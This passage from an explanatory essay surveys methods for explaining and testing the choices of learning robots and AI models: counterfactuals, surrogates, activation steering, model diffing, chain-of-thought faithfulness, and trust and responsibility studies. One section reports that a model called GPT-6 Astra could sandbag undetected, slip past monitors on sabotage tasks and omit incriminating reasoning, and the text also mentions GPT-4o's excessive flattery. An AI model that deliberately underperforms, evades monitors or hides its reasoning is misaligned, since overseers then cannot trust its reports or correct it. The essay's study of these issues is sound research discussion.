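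RACCER-Rewind changes the past but keeps the policy fixed, so it does not reach the level of history. It could find that the delivery robot would have met no bed if it had waited for two minutes at the pharmacy. But it could not find that a better trip last week would have lowered the robot's estimate for corridor A, because a robot with a different estimate would be a different version.

### Picking the choices worth explaining

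Research in this field usually explains fixed policies. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) covers more than 250 papers, including many that train a simpler surrogate model to imitate a policy. Saulières defines post-hoc explanations as those that come after the agent's learning phase, but that phase doesn't end for a robot that keeps learning while it works.

*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) presents XRL-DINE, a method designed for policies that learn during operation, and tests it on a simulated web application that adjusts itself to its number of visitors. The method uses reward decomposition, with a separate learner for each component of the reward. In a web application, these components might be user satisfaction and server costs. The learners update their values as the system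 runs, so the explanation always uses the current values.

A system that continuously makes decisions produces more explanations than anyone can read, so XRL-DINE has to select among them. It borrows the idea from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which picks out significant moments in an agent's experience. One of the original measures is whether an agent takes many different actions in the same situation. Feit and colleagues point out that this is of little use once learning has settled, since the agent then takes the same action every time, so they use the action values instead.

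XRL-DINE marks a decision as important if, for at least one component, the values of the possible actions differ by more than a threshold ρ and the action with the highest value is not the one the system took. In the example with 82 and 85 points, corridor A scores 4 points higher than B on the disturbance component, but the robot took B. If that 4-point gap exceeds ρ, the trip appears on the engineer's dashboard with A as the contrasting action. Raising ρ reduces the number of trips shown.

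The dashboard also marks the present situation as a turning point if every possible action is predicted to lead to a better situation, or every one to a worse situation, by more than another threshold, φ. XRL-DINE has to learn an approximate model of the surroundings to make these predictions, because the learners don't have one. It also shows how much each component contributed, after subtracting the value of that component's worst action to make the differences between actions easier to see.

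Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) later added written counterfactuals to the method and tried it with 54 software engineers in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*. The method works only with learners that estimate action values, so it can't be used with the bike-sharing policy or most vision-language-action models.

XRL-DINE keeps up with a changing policy, but its test for important decisions doesn't detect the change. The original delivery robot's only goal is to save time, so its one component always favours the corridor the robot takes. The test would therefore never mark a trip as important, not even the first one after the switch from A to B, which the nurse is most likely to ask about. A hospital could add a simple test that runs the robot's previous version on the same inputs and marks any trip on which the two versions disagree.

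### When the robot has changed again

An explanation of a past choice stays true when the robot changes, but people may rely on it for too long. Suppose the robot takes corridor B and the trip lasts 100 seconds. Its estimate for B rises from 70 to 85 seconds, so it goes back to A. The nurse, who heard an hour ago that B was quicker, again expects the wrong corridor. The table shows what each method requires to explain an old choice and to keep up with a new version of the robot.

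| Method | Needed for an old choice | To redo after a self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | The logged estimates | One subtraction |
| Contrast from a plan tree | The old tree and the conditions that held | Run the filter on the new tree |
| Belief tracing | The rules and beliefs of that version | Trace again with the new rules |
| Advisors' support | All the ratings, or the old spatial model | Compute again, in about 3 milliseconds |
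| Reward decomposition | Each component's value for each action | Nothing extra, unless the reward itself changes |
| Counterfactual search | The old policy and a simulator | Search again, for 35 to 191 seconds |
| Counterfactual generator | A generator trained for that version | Train again, for about 14 hours |
| XRL-DINE | The logged component values | Nothing extra for the values; its model of the surroundings must keep up |

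The robot can avoid much of this work by storing the comparison when it makes the choice. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, a design in which a robot logs the alternatives it considered, why it chose the one it did, and the conditions under which it would have chosen otherwise. In a simulated warehouse, a robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away and logged a collision risk of 0.70. It also logged that it would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. Producing these records took about a tenth of a millisecond per decision.

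Temel reports that an investigator could reconstruct 98.1% of 500 decisions, but he also counts 23 that were not fully reconstructable, which would make the figure 95.4%. Either figure mostly reflects the failure rates he built into the simulation. A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a reason, even if that reason is not the true one.

Logged conditions also apply to only one version of the robot. If the warehouse robot later learned to stop only for people within 1.2 metres, a worker who remembered the old explanation would expect it to stop for someone 1.5 metres away, but it would keep moving.

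## Explaining choices made by neural networks and language models

When a vision-language-action model steers the delivery robot into corridor B, the log contains no estimate for either corridor. An engineer who has the stored version of the model can still fit a simpler model that imitates it, examine the original model's internal computations or, if the original can write, ask it to explain the choice.

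### Fitting a simpler model to the robot's choices

A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates a policy. To build one, the engineer runs the stored version of the policy on many recorded situations, notes its choice in each, and trains the surrogate to make the same choices. Decision trees are the most common form, used in 17 of the 34 papers on surrogates that Saulières lists.

Suppose the tree for version 57 predicts corridor B before ten o'clock and corridor A otherwise, and that it matches the robot's choice in 950 of 1,000 recorded situations. Its *fidelity*, the share of choices on which it agrees with the policy, is then 95%. A nurse can follow this tree easily. But the network may be responding to the morning light in the corridor rather than the time, and the engineer would discover this only when the days got shorter.

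Fidelity also weights every choice equally. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes surrogates for policies that play video games. In one game, a surrogate matched 82.9% of a policy's choices and still played badly. In another, a decision tree matched only 54.7% and played slightly better than the policy. That tree might be useful as a player, but it explains the policy poorly.

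Tests on stored situations can also miss jerky control. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a neural network balanced a pole on a moving cart with smooth pushes. A decision tree closely matched the network's forces in stored situations, but it could choose only from a limited set of force levels. When the tree controlled the cart, it switched the force rapidly back and forth. *ORCAID* (2026) uses rules designed for continuous movements. They matched the original policies more closely than most other surrogates did and were also smaller.

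A tree fitted to one version of a robot may misdescribe the next. Suppose the delivery robot learns that beds block corridor A only on weekdays and starts using A on weekend mornings. If 60 of the 1,000 situations are weekend mornings, and the tree used to be right about all of them, it is now wrong about all 60, but its fidelity falls only from 95% to 89%.

The engineer could run both versions of the robot on the same situations and fit a decision tree that predicts where they disagree. Here, that tree would pick out weekend mornings. This is safer than fitting a new tree to the robot's choices and comparing it with the old one, because small changes in the data can rearrange a decision tree. The new tree might start with a question about the battery even if the robot's behaviour had barely changed.

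### Hiding part of the input

*Input attribution* measures how much each part of the input contributed to a choice. The simplest method is to hide one part and see what changes. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) masked one section of the image that a simulated two-armed robot received, and the robot's success at transferring a cube fell from 100% to 10%. The robot evidently needed that section, but the test doesn't show whether it was needed to find the cube or to guide the robot's own gripper.

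Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, put a number on the contribution of the whole image in models that choose a car's direction. They replaced the image v with a black one, ṽ, and calculated

c = log p(d | v, instruction) − log p(d | ṽ, instruction)

where p(d | …) is the probability that the model gives to decision d. The average was 0.25 for a model that reasoned in writing before deciding and 1.27 for one that decided first. If these are natural logarithms, seeing the image typically made d about 1.3 times as probable in the first model and 3.6 times in the second. But d is the correct decision, not necessarily the one the model made, so the measure is less useful for explaining a mistake. A black image is also unlike anything a driving model normally receives, and it may react to the strangeness.

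Grant and colleagues also hid the instruction. They tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, on simulated tasks. Removing the instruction cut its success rate from 91.0% to 31.6% when the scene gave clear clues to the task, and from 92.6% to 5.8% when one scene allowed several goals. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 96.0% of trials without an instruction when the clues were clear.

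A model can be sensitive to an instruction without understanding it. When the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction from each model's internal activity with over 99% accuracy. A network can therefore hold information that has little effect on the robot's movements. To find out what does affect them, researchers have to change the network's internal activity.

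### Changing what happens inside the network

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them on. A *feature* is a pattern in these numbers that a person can name, such as "slow". To test a feature, researchers strengthen or remove it while the robot is running and observe how the robot's movement changes.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found the words most closely associated with each neuron's output, then strengthened groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". In simulation, the gripper moved about 28% farther on average when they strengthened the "fast" group than when they strengthened the "slow" one. On a real arm, strengthening the "low" group kept the arm from lifting a toy as high. Strengthening the "slow" group made the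 model propose slower movements, though the arm carried out the unaltered movements in that test. Strengthening "high" or "fast" made little difference, perhaps because the model's usual movements were already high and fast.

Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations in two late layers during one task, then inserted them while the model was given a different scene and instruction. By their main measure, the model followed the movements of the recorded task 99.6% of the time, in tests covering 1,968 episodes. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, but GR00T's figure fell to 6.7% when they compared the gripper's velocity instead.

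The researchers repeated the test on a real arm with two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When they requested one task and inserted activations recorded during the other, the arm did the recorded task in all 26 trials. With the tasks swapped, it did so in 18 of 26. It never did so without the inserted activations. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, and in all 50 trials the arm reached for the place where the object had been. The activations therefore represented a movement to a fixed place, not the goal "pick up the toy". Without the insertion, the arm went to the object's new position, so other parts of the network could normally correct for the change.

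To find features without choosing the words in advance, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Disappointingly, removing a feature often has no effect. This happened in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task that Grant and colleagues tried, depending on the model. They think each concept is spread over several features, so the others compensate when one is removed, as with the delivery robot's two notes about corridor A.

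A dictionary can also look accurate but omit something essential. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over 50 steps of movement, and their autoencoder reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the averages. But when π0.5 ran on these reproductions, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object and gripping it.

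### Comparing two versions of a network

An engineer who wants to know what an update changed doesn't need to understand the whole network. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares this to how programmers review changes to code without rereading all of it. The paper suggests that model diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its public release.

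A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two networks at once. It describes the activations of both with one dictionary of features, so features that only one network uses are candidates for what changed between them. Researchers then strengthen such a feature to check whether it produces the new behaviour. Small changes are easy to miss because features that both networks share can fill most of the dictionary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences. In tests on ten language models that researchers had altered with narrow extra training, it found a feature linked to the altered behaviour in all ten, while an earlier method succeeded on six.

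Those tests may make the method look more effective than it is. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), training on one narrow subject leaves unusually obvious traces. A robot that learned only about corridor A might be similarly easy to study, but a fleet's shared policy, retrained on thousands of varied trips, probably would not be.

Crosscoders don't appear to have been tried on two versions of a robot's network. Häon and colleagues made a simpler comparison of a robot model, π0-FAST, before and after extra training on robot demonstrations. They counted which outputs the neurons favoured in each version. Almost all the largest changes concerned codes for movements, while words common in the new instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent as before. This suggests that the training mainly changed which movements the model favoured,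 but Häon and colleagues didn't trace any particular choice to these changes. People also chose the training data, so the robot didn't modify itself.

They also warn that a feature's meaning can change between models and tasks, and over time. A feature that made one version of the delivery robot slow down near beds might do something else in the next version, so the engineer would have to repeat the experiment before using the old label in an explanation.

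### Reasoning written before an action

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the robot moves. A nurse could read these sentences without special tools. They explain the movement only if changing them changes what the robot does.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this with DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before each group of ten movements. The ten simulated tasks shared one scene, so the image alone couldn't show which task was wanted. In some conditions they swapped the names of objects, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

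| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the model writes when given the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows the model had the same wrong instruction, and replacing its reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points. The reasoning therefore affected the movements, but it didn't fully determine them, because the model still succeeded in about three-quarters of trials when its reasoning named the wrong objects. Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal, but it was 38 points below. On three other groups of tasks, where the scene or the form of the task left less to be specified in words,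 swapping objects in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

Lin and colleagues found an even larger effect in a driving model. When they replaced its reasoning with text that didn't fit the scene, its score for choosing the correct direction fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Reversing only the direction words lowered the score to 16.80%. When they had the model plot a path to a target, the mismatched text raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The same kind of written reasoning can therefore strongly affect which direction a model chooses but have little effect on the exact path it plots.

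Putting the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In the driving model, the correct direction was typically about six times as probable with the model's own reasoning as with meaningless filler. Lin and colleagues trained another copy on examples that were half reasoning-first and half decision-first. When this copy reasoned first, its reasoning made the correct direction only about 1.4 times as probable, though its overall score was almost the same. A nurse could not detect this difference by reading the two models' output.

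*Fast ECoT* (2025) uses another test, cutting off the reasoning after each step and making the model act immediately. If the action already matches the final one, the remaining steps made no difference. The action with no reasoning was notably close to the final action, probably because the researchers started from a model that had learned to act without reasoning.

An update can also improve a robot's actions without improving its written reasoning. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The later version often planned a path closer to an expert's even when its written reasoning was no better or was worse. This is a particular danger for a self-modifying robot, because an update gate that measured only delivery times would accept such a change, and staff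 would keep reading reasoning that had less and less to do with the route.

Foutter and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a second model to detect contradictions between the scene, the written reasoning and the planned movement. They rewarded the driving model for consistency, and it scored 18% higher on faithfulness than a model trained only to reduce path errors. It also responded better to rare situations. But their faithfulness score measures consistency, and they acknowledge that a model could write a perfectly consistent account while computing its action in another way.

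### When a model's reasoning becomes less revealing

Many robots now rely on general language models for planning or writing code, so evidence about these models matters too. Trinh and colleagues cite an encouraging 2025 experiment in which Scott Emmons and colleagues forced a wrong intermediate step into a language model's reasoning on text tasks, and the final answer followed it. Emmons and colleagues argue that when a model can't solve a problem without writing its reasoning down, the important steps have to appear there. But a model may not need to write down any steps for an easy choice, such as one between two corridors.

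The chain of thought may also be less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the coding agent in the EmbodiedEvo tests, reports that Astra is less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

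OpenAI stresses that the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. However, the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reports a decline in the company's standard evaluations. All of these tests are for misbehaviour, and they don't measure whether a robot running Astra would give the true reason for an ordinary choice of corridor. But a model that can leave out incriminating reasons can presumably leave out ordinary ones too.

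OpenAI still monitors Astra's reasoning, with good reason. According to Gizmodo, the company has said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, and several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper that described it as valuable but "fragile". Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by Astra's use of a *looped transformer*, a network that passes data through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would take the idea further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

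In the hospital, the robot's written reasoning is worth saving with every choice. If the robot writes "a bed is blocking corridor A" and then takes corridor B, an engineer can check that claim against the camera image and edit the sentence to test whether it affects the choice. But she shouldn't treat the reasoning as a record of what the network computed. If it doesn't mention the battery, for example, that is only weak evidence that the battery made no difference.

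### Explanations written afterwards

Lin and colleagues found that models performed better when they decided first and explained second, even though an explanation written after a choice cannot have caused it. The driving model's score for directions rose from 72.14% to 74.50%, and a simulated robot arm's success rate rose from 67.1% to 69.2%. The arm succeeded in 62.0% of trials when trained without reasoning, so learning to explain seems to have improved its decisions. The two orders require different training, so the gain may not come from the order alone.

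A hospital could therefore have to choose between a slightly better robot that explains its choice afterwards and one whose reasoning might have influenced its choice. The explanation written afterwards may still be accurate, because the same network writes it from the same image. But the engineer can't test it by editing the text and seeing whether the robot chooses differently, since the robot has already chosen.

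A separate language model can also write the explanation from the robot's log. For a robot with readable estimates, the engineer gives the model the record of the choice and the nurse's question, and requires it to cite a log entry for every claim. From the entries for version 57, which estimate 85 seconds for corridor A and 80 for B, the model could correctly write that the robot expected B to be 5 seconds faster. If it added "because a bed was blocking corridor A", it would also have to cite an entry from the earlier trip that raised the estimate for A. A simple program can check that the cited entries exist and that the numbers match. To check the causal claim, the engineer has to replay the robot's updates without that trip and see whether it still expects B to be faster.

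The same method works much less well for a robot steered by a neural network. Its log contains an image of corridor A with a bed in it and a movement towards corridor B. A language model would very likely attribute the movement to the bed, as a person would, even if the network had turned for some other reason. Gaps in the log make this problem worse, as in the spreadsheet experiment with damaged records. The engineer can prompt the language model for several possible causes, then run the stored version on the same image with the bed removed.

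## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

An explanation can be useful without being true. A nurse who was told that the delivery robot takes corridor B before ten o'clock would know where to meet it each morning, even if its network were actually responding to the light. A true explanation, on the other hand, doesn't help her if she can't understand it. Engineers therefore have to test an explanation's *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it matches the process that produced the choice, separately from its usefulness. They can test faithfulness on the robot, but they have to test usefulness with people.

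### Predicting new choices

People should be able to use a faithful explanation to predict choices other than the one it was written for. The engineer can take 50 recorded situations that were not used to write the explanation, predict each choice from the rule "corridor B before ten, otherwise A", and then run the stored version of the robot to check the predictions.

Suppose she gets 45 right. (The figures for the delivery robot are again illustrative.) That sounds impressive, but the robot took corridor A in 40 of the 50 situations, so somebody who always answered "A" would have got 40 right. A fairer score is the share of this trivial baseline's errors that the explanation removes:

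score = (45 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 0.5

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that is no better than naming the commonest action scores 0.

Even the improvement of five could be luck. The rule and the baseline differ only for trips before ten. If there were nine such trips and the rule was right about seven, a result at least that good would happen by chance about 9% of the time. With 200 situations and the same proportions, it would happen less than once in a thousand times. The engineer should also include some situations close to ten o'clock, where the choice should switch if the rule is right.

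### Changing the stated cause

The time and the light usually change together, so accurate predictions can't show which one the robot responds to. To separate them, the engineer replays the morning trips with the clock set to noon and the camera images unchanged. She then replays them with the original clock times and images taken at noon. If the robot still takes B in the first replay but switches to A in the second, the explanation gives the wrong cause, despite its 45 correct predictions.

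This test needs a baseline too, because a network may react to almost any change. If resetting the clock switches the choice on 6 of 20 morning trips, and changing the battery reading switches it on 5, the time of day is hardly a better explanation than the battery. If the choice doesn't switch, the explanation may still be true, because the robot may have a second reason that is enough by itself, as with its two notes about beds and floor-cleaning in corridor A.

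### When an explanation expires

The engineer wrote the rule for version 57. After an update, she runs version 58 on the same 50 situations, and the rule now correctly predicts only 30 of its choices. The building can't have caused the drop, because the situations are identical. Version 58 takes corridor A in 35 of the 50 situations, so the rule is now less accurate than always answering "A".

The rule still describes version 57 as well as before, but it is no longer a reliable guide to the robot on the ward. It should therefore include a version number and a test result, such as "version 57, right in 45 of 50 situations, baseline 40".

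An explanation can remain true after the robot modifies itself. If the robot has only learned a better place to park, the rule about corridors will probably still hold. The engineer can repeat the test after each modification and either renew the label or withdraw the explanation.

If she can't replay the robot, staff on the ward can count how often an explanation is wrong and report it if it fails on three or more of ten trips. An explanation that is still right 90% of the time would be reported about 7% of the time, and one that is now right only 60% of the time would be reported about 83% of the time.

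### Studies with people

Researchers often test explanations without involving people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers. Some of those studies asked whether people believed an explanation was useful, which doesn't show that it was.

Metzger and colleagues tested XRL-DINE, the dashboard that breaks down a learning system's choices by goal, with 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers. The participants examined 21 steps of a web application's operation and answered eight multiple-choice questions, such as why the system had made a decision and which goal an alternative would have served. They got 76% right on average, compared with 21% for random guessing. They did worst, at 72%, on the questions about why the system had made one decision rather than another.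 Their ratings of the dashboard's usefulness were 64% positive and 15% negative.

Everyone in the study used the dashboard. Metzger and colleagues thought it would be unfair to compare them with people who lacked it, because those people could only have guessed. But a group given a plain log of the system's actions and rewards would have shown how much the dashboard added. Another 23 people did not finish the questionnaire, and they may have found it harder than those who did. Participants could also see the dashboard as they answered, so the 76% measures how well they could read it, not whether they could predict the system's next decision.

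In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) did test whether people could predict a robot's actions. Their robot had learned to open medicine bottles from 64 human demonstrations. They divided 150 people (all students, according to UCLA Samueli's *In Robots We Trust*) into five groups and showed them videos of the robot succeeding once and failing once. One group got no explanation. Three groups saw a live display of the robot's plan, of the forces on its gripper, or of both. The last group read a short summary afterwards. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

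Participants who saw the plan, with or without the forces, trusted the robot more and predicted its actions better than those who had no explanation. Seeing the forces alone made no clear difference to trust. The written summary improved predictions but not trust, which suggests that people can understand a robot better without trusting it more.

The evidence for some of these differences is modest. Five groups allow ten comparisons, and under a strict correction for ten comparisons, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.5% of the time. Only the better predictions by the two groups that saw the plan meet this standard. The summary's effect on predictions does not, because chance would produce a result like it 3.6% of the time.

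Accurate prediction, which Edmonds and colleagues treat as a second measure of trust, does not necessarily show trust, because someone might accurately predict that the robot is about to fail. Their comparison of trust with performance is more useful. The robot relied heavily on the forces to open the hardest bottle to unlock, yet showing people those forces earned little trust. A company that chose explanations by their trust ratings could therefore leave out part of what determined the robot's actions.

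Winikoff found that an explanation can make people less confident. He analysed answers from 104 people who read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with full, contrastive or no explanations. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone with none. With full explanations the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. Contrastive explanations produced reliably more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed reliably from no explanation.

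In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. When Winikoff asked all the participants to compare the two kinds of explanation, they preferred the full one only in those two scenarios. Asking people which explanation they like is therefore a poor way to learn how it affects their judgement. Trust also correlated with participants' general attitudes to technology, at 0.52 for the pancake robot and 0.38 for the drone.

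People may not notice changes in their own trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), explanations affected participants' trust at first, but the effect disappeared over repeated trials. Survey answers didn't reveal these changes. Rosenthal and Carter detected them by giving participants a second task to do while they supervised the robot.

These results provide little evidence about self-modifying robots, because no participant had to judge a system that changed between explanations. Metzger and colleagues used steps recorded after the system's learning had first settled, the bottle-opening robot had finished learning before the videos, and Winikoff's systems followed fixed plans. A hospital could test the effect of such a change in a simulator by teaching nurses the rule for version 57, switching to version 58, and telling only half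 of them about the switch. It could then count how many in each group kept relying on the old rule.

### When more trust does harm

Winikoff describes his two systems as trustworthy, so more trust in them was presumably good. But an explanation does harm if it makes people trust a robot more when the robot is wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot proposes 100 routes, 80 good and 20 bad, and nurses can accept or reject each one. The table compares three groups of nurses.

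| Explanation | Good proposals accepted (of 80) | Bad proposals accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuasive | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| Informative | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation would do best in a trust questionnaire, because the nurses accept 95 proposals instead of 70. But they accept 95% of both the good and the bad proposals, so they no longer distinguish between them. They make 77 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 they would make by accepting everything unread. With the informative explanation, they accept only 76 proposals but reject 16 of the 20 bad ones, and make 88 correct decisions.

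Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the robot is in the situation at hand. Calibration is harder with a self-modifying robot, because one update may make it less reliable while the staff's trust, built up over months, stays the same. Alaieri and Vellino want trust to come from repeated good experience, but much of that experience may be with versions that no longer exist.

Alaieri and Vellino also suggest that explanations could impress people and eventually convince them that robots make better ethical decisions than humans do. A fluent but false explanation could do the same. A hospital should therefore test whether an explanation is faithful before using it to win trust.

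### Who is responsible for a choice nobody foresaw

Alaieri and Vellino conclude that unpredictability combined with autonomy may give a machine more responsibility while making it harder to trust. They are right about trust if they mean people have less reason to trust such a machine. But Winikoff's participants trusted the systems about as much without an explanation as with one, so people may trust it anyway.

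Their claim about responsibility is less convincing. They argue that manufacturers and users are responsible for a robot whose actions are entirely predictable, but that a robot should be considered responsible itself if it is more like a child who learns from experience to make its own decisions. They observe that many people blamed the chatbot Tay, not Microsoft, for its racist remarks. Yet they themselves call Tay blameless because it did not intend to offend.

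Unpredictability is a poor basis for responsibility because it depends on the observer. The engineer can read the delivery robot's estimates and so predict its choices better than the nurse can, but whether the robot is responsible for a late delivery can't depend on which of them is judging. A robot that picked corridors at random would be even harder to predict, and nobody would think that made it more responsible.

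Learning isn't enough to make a robot responsible either, since the delivery robot learns by averaging two numbers. Children become responsible as they come to understand reasons and criticism, and adults answer for them until then. If the comparison with children holds, somebody should answer for a robot while it learns.

Alaieri and Vellino also report the view that people remain responsible. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik argues that robots only run programs that express human intentions. Wendell Wallach, who writes on the ethics of technology, holds people and corporations responsible for all the harm technology causes. If they could pass responsibility to the machine, some might build or use dangerous robots more freely. "The Rules", guidelines for computer professionals, makes the people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects.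 The word "foreseeable" leaves room for an objection, because a learning robot may do something nobody foresaw.

Matthias made this objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A machine's manual describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility. If the machine departs from its manual, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so perhaps neither the operator nor the manufacturer has enough control to be responsible.

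One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself to the building. It also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines, so it has to deal with a growing class of actions for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

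Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is the most important one. The manufacturer can foresee that somebody will get stuck, even if it can't foresee which executive, and it can program the lift to answer every call within five minutes. Matthias objects that statistics about a machine don't rule out a particular error. But people are often responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will harm, as a hospital is if it leaves a wet floor unmarked.

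The gap also depends on which part of the robot changes. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct explicit rules. He argues that designers lose some control with neural networks, more with systems that keep learning while in use, and still more with programs that evolve other programs. By his reasoning, a robot that writes its lessons as readable notes leaves a smaller gap than one that retrains its weights.

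*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily bad. Matthias himself notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through insurance or taxes, so the victim can still receive compensation.

A robot could still learn something harmful even if the manufacturer set sensible limits and gave proper warnings, and the hospital followed the instructions. Such cases are probably much rarer than Matthias's argument implies. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

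### What an explanation can settle about blame

Alaieri and Vellino borrow a distinction between causing an outcome, having a duty because of one's role, and deserving praise or blame. An explanation of a robot's choice mostly helps with the first.

Suppose a delivery robot without a shield brushes against a visitor. Replay shows that version 57 would have passed her at 45 cm, but version 58 tried to pass at 10 cm because it had learned that narrow gaps save time. From the replay, the engineer can identify the modification, the trips that led to it and the update gate that let it through, but not whose job it was to set a minimum distance, which depends on the contract, the instructions and the law.

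Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what they knew and what they could reasonably have done. Records can help establish what they knew. For example, a report of three near misses, sent to the manufacturer a week earlier, would show that the manufacturer had been warned. But to judge whether it should have acted on the warning, investigators also need a standard of reasonable care, which the robot's log can't provide.

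The wording of the question can also shift the blame. If an investigator asks why the robot passed at 10 cm rather than 45, the answer is the modification. If she asks why it passed at all rather than waiting, the answer may be that its designers never gave it the option to wait. Both answers are true, but the second implicates the designers more directly. Investigators should ask about several alternatives, and anyone who might be at fault should not choose those alternatives alone.

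Contrastive explanations seem to help with such judgements. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. People given contrastive explanations were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss than people given ordinary ones, though they understood the vehicle no better.

Sometimes nobody will be able to explain a robot's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people expect an account after something goes wrong, and complex systems make it harder to determine who is responsible. But if the lack of an explanation excused everyone, manufacturers would do best to keep no records. A manufacturer that sells a robot whose choices nobody can reconstruct should answer for selling it, even if it could not have predicted the accident.
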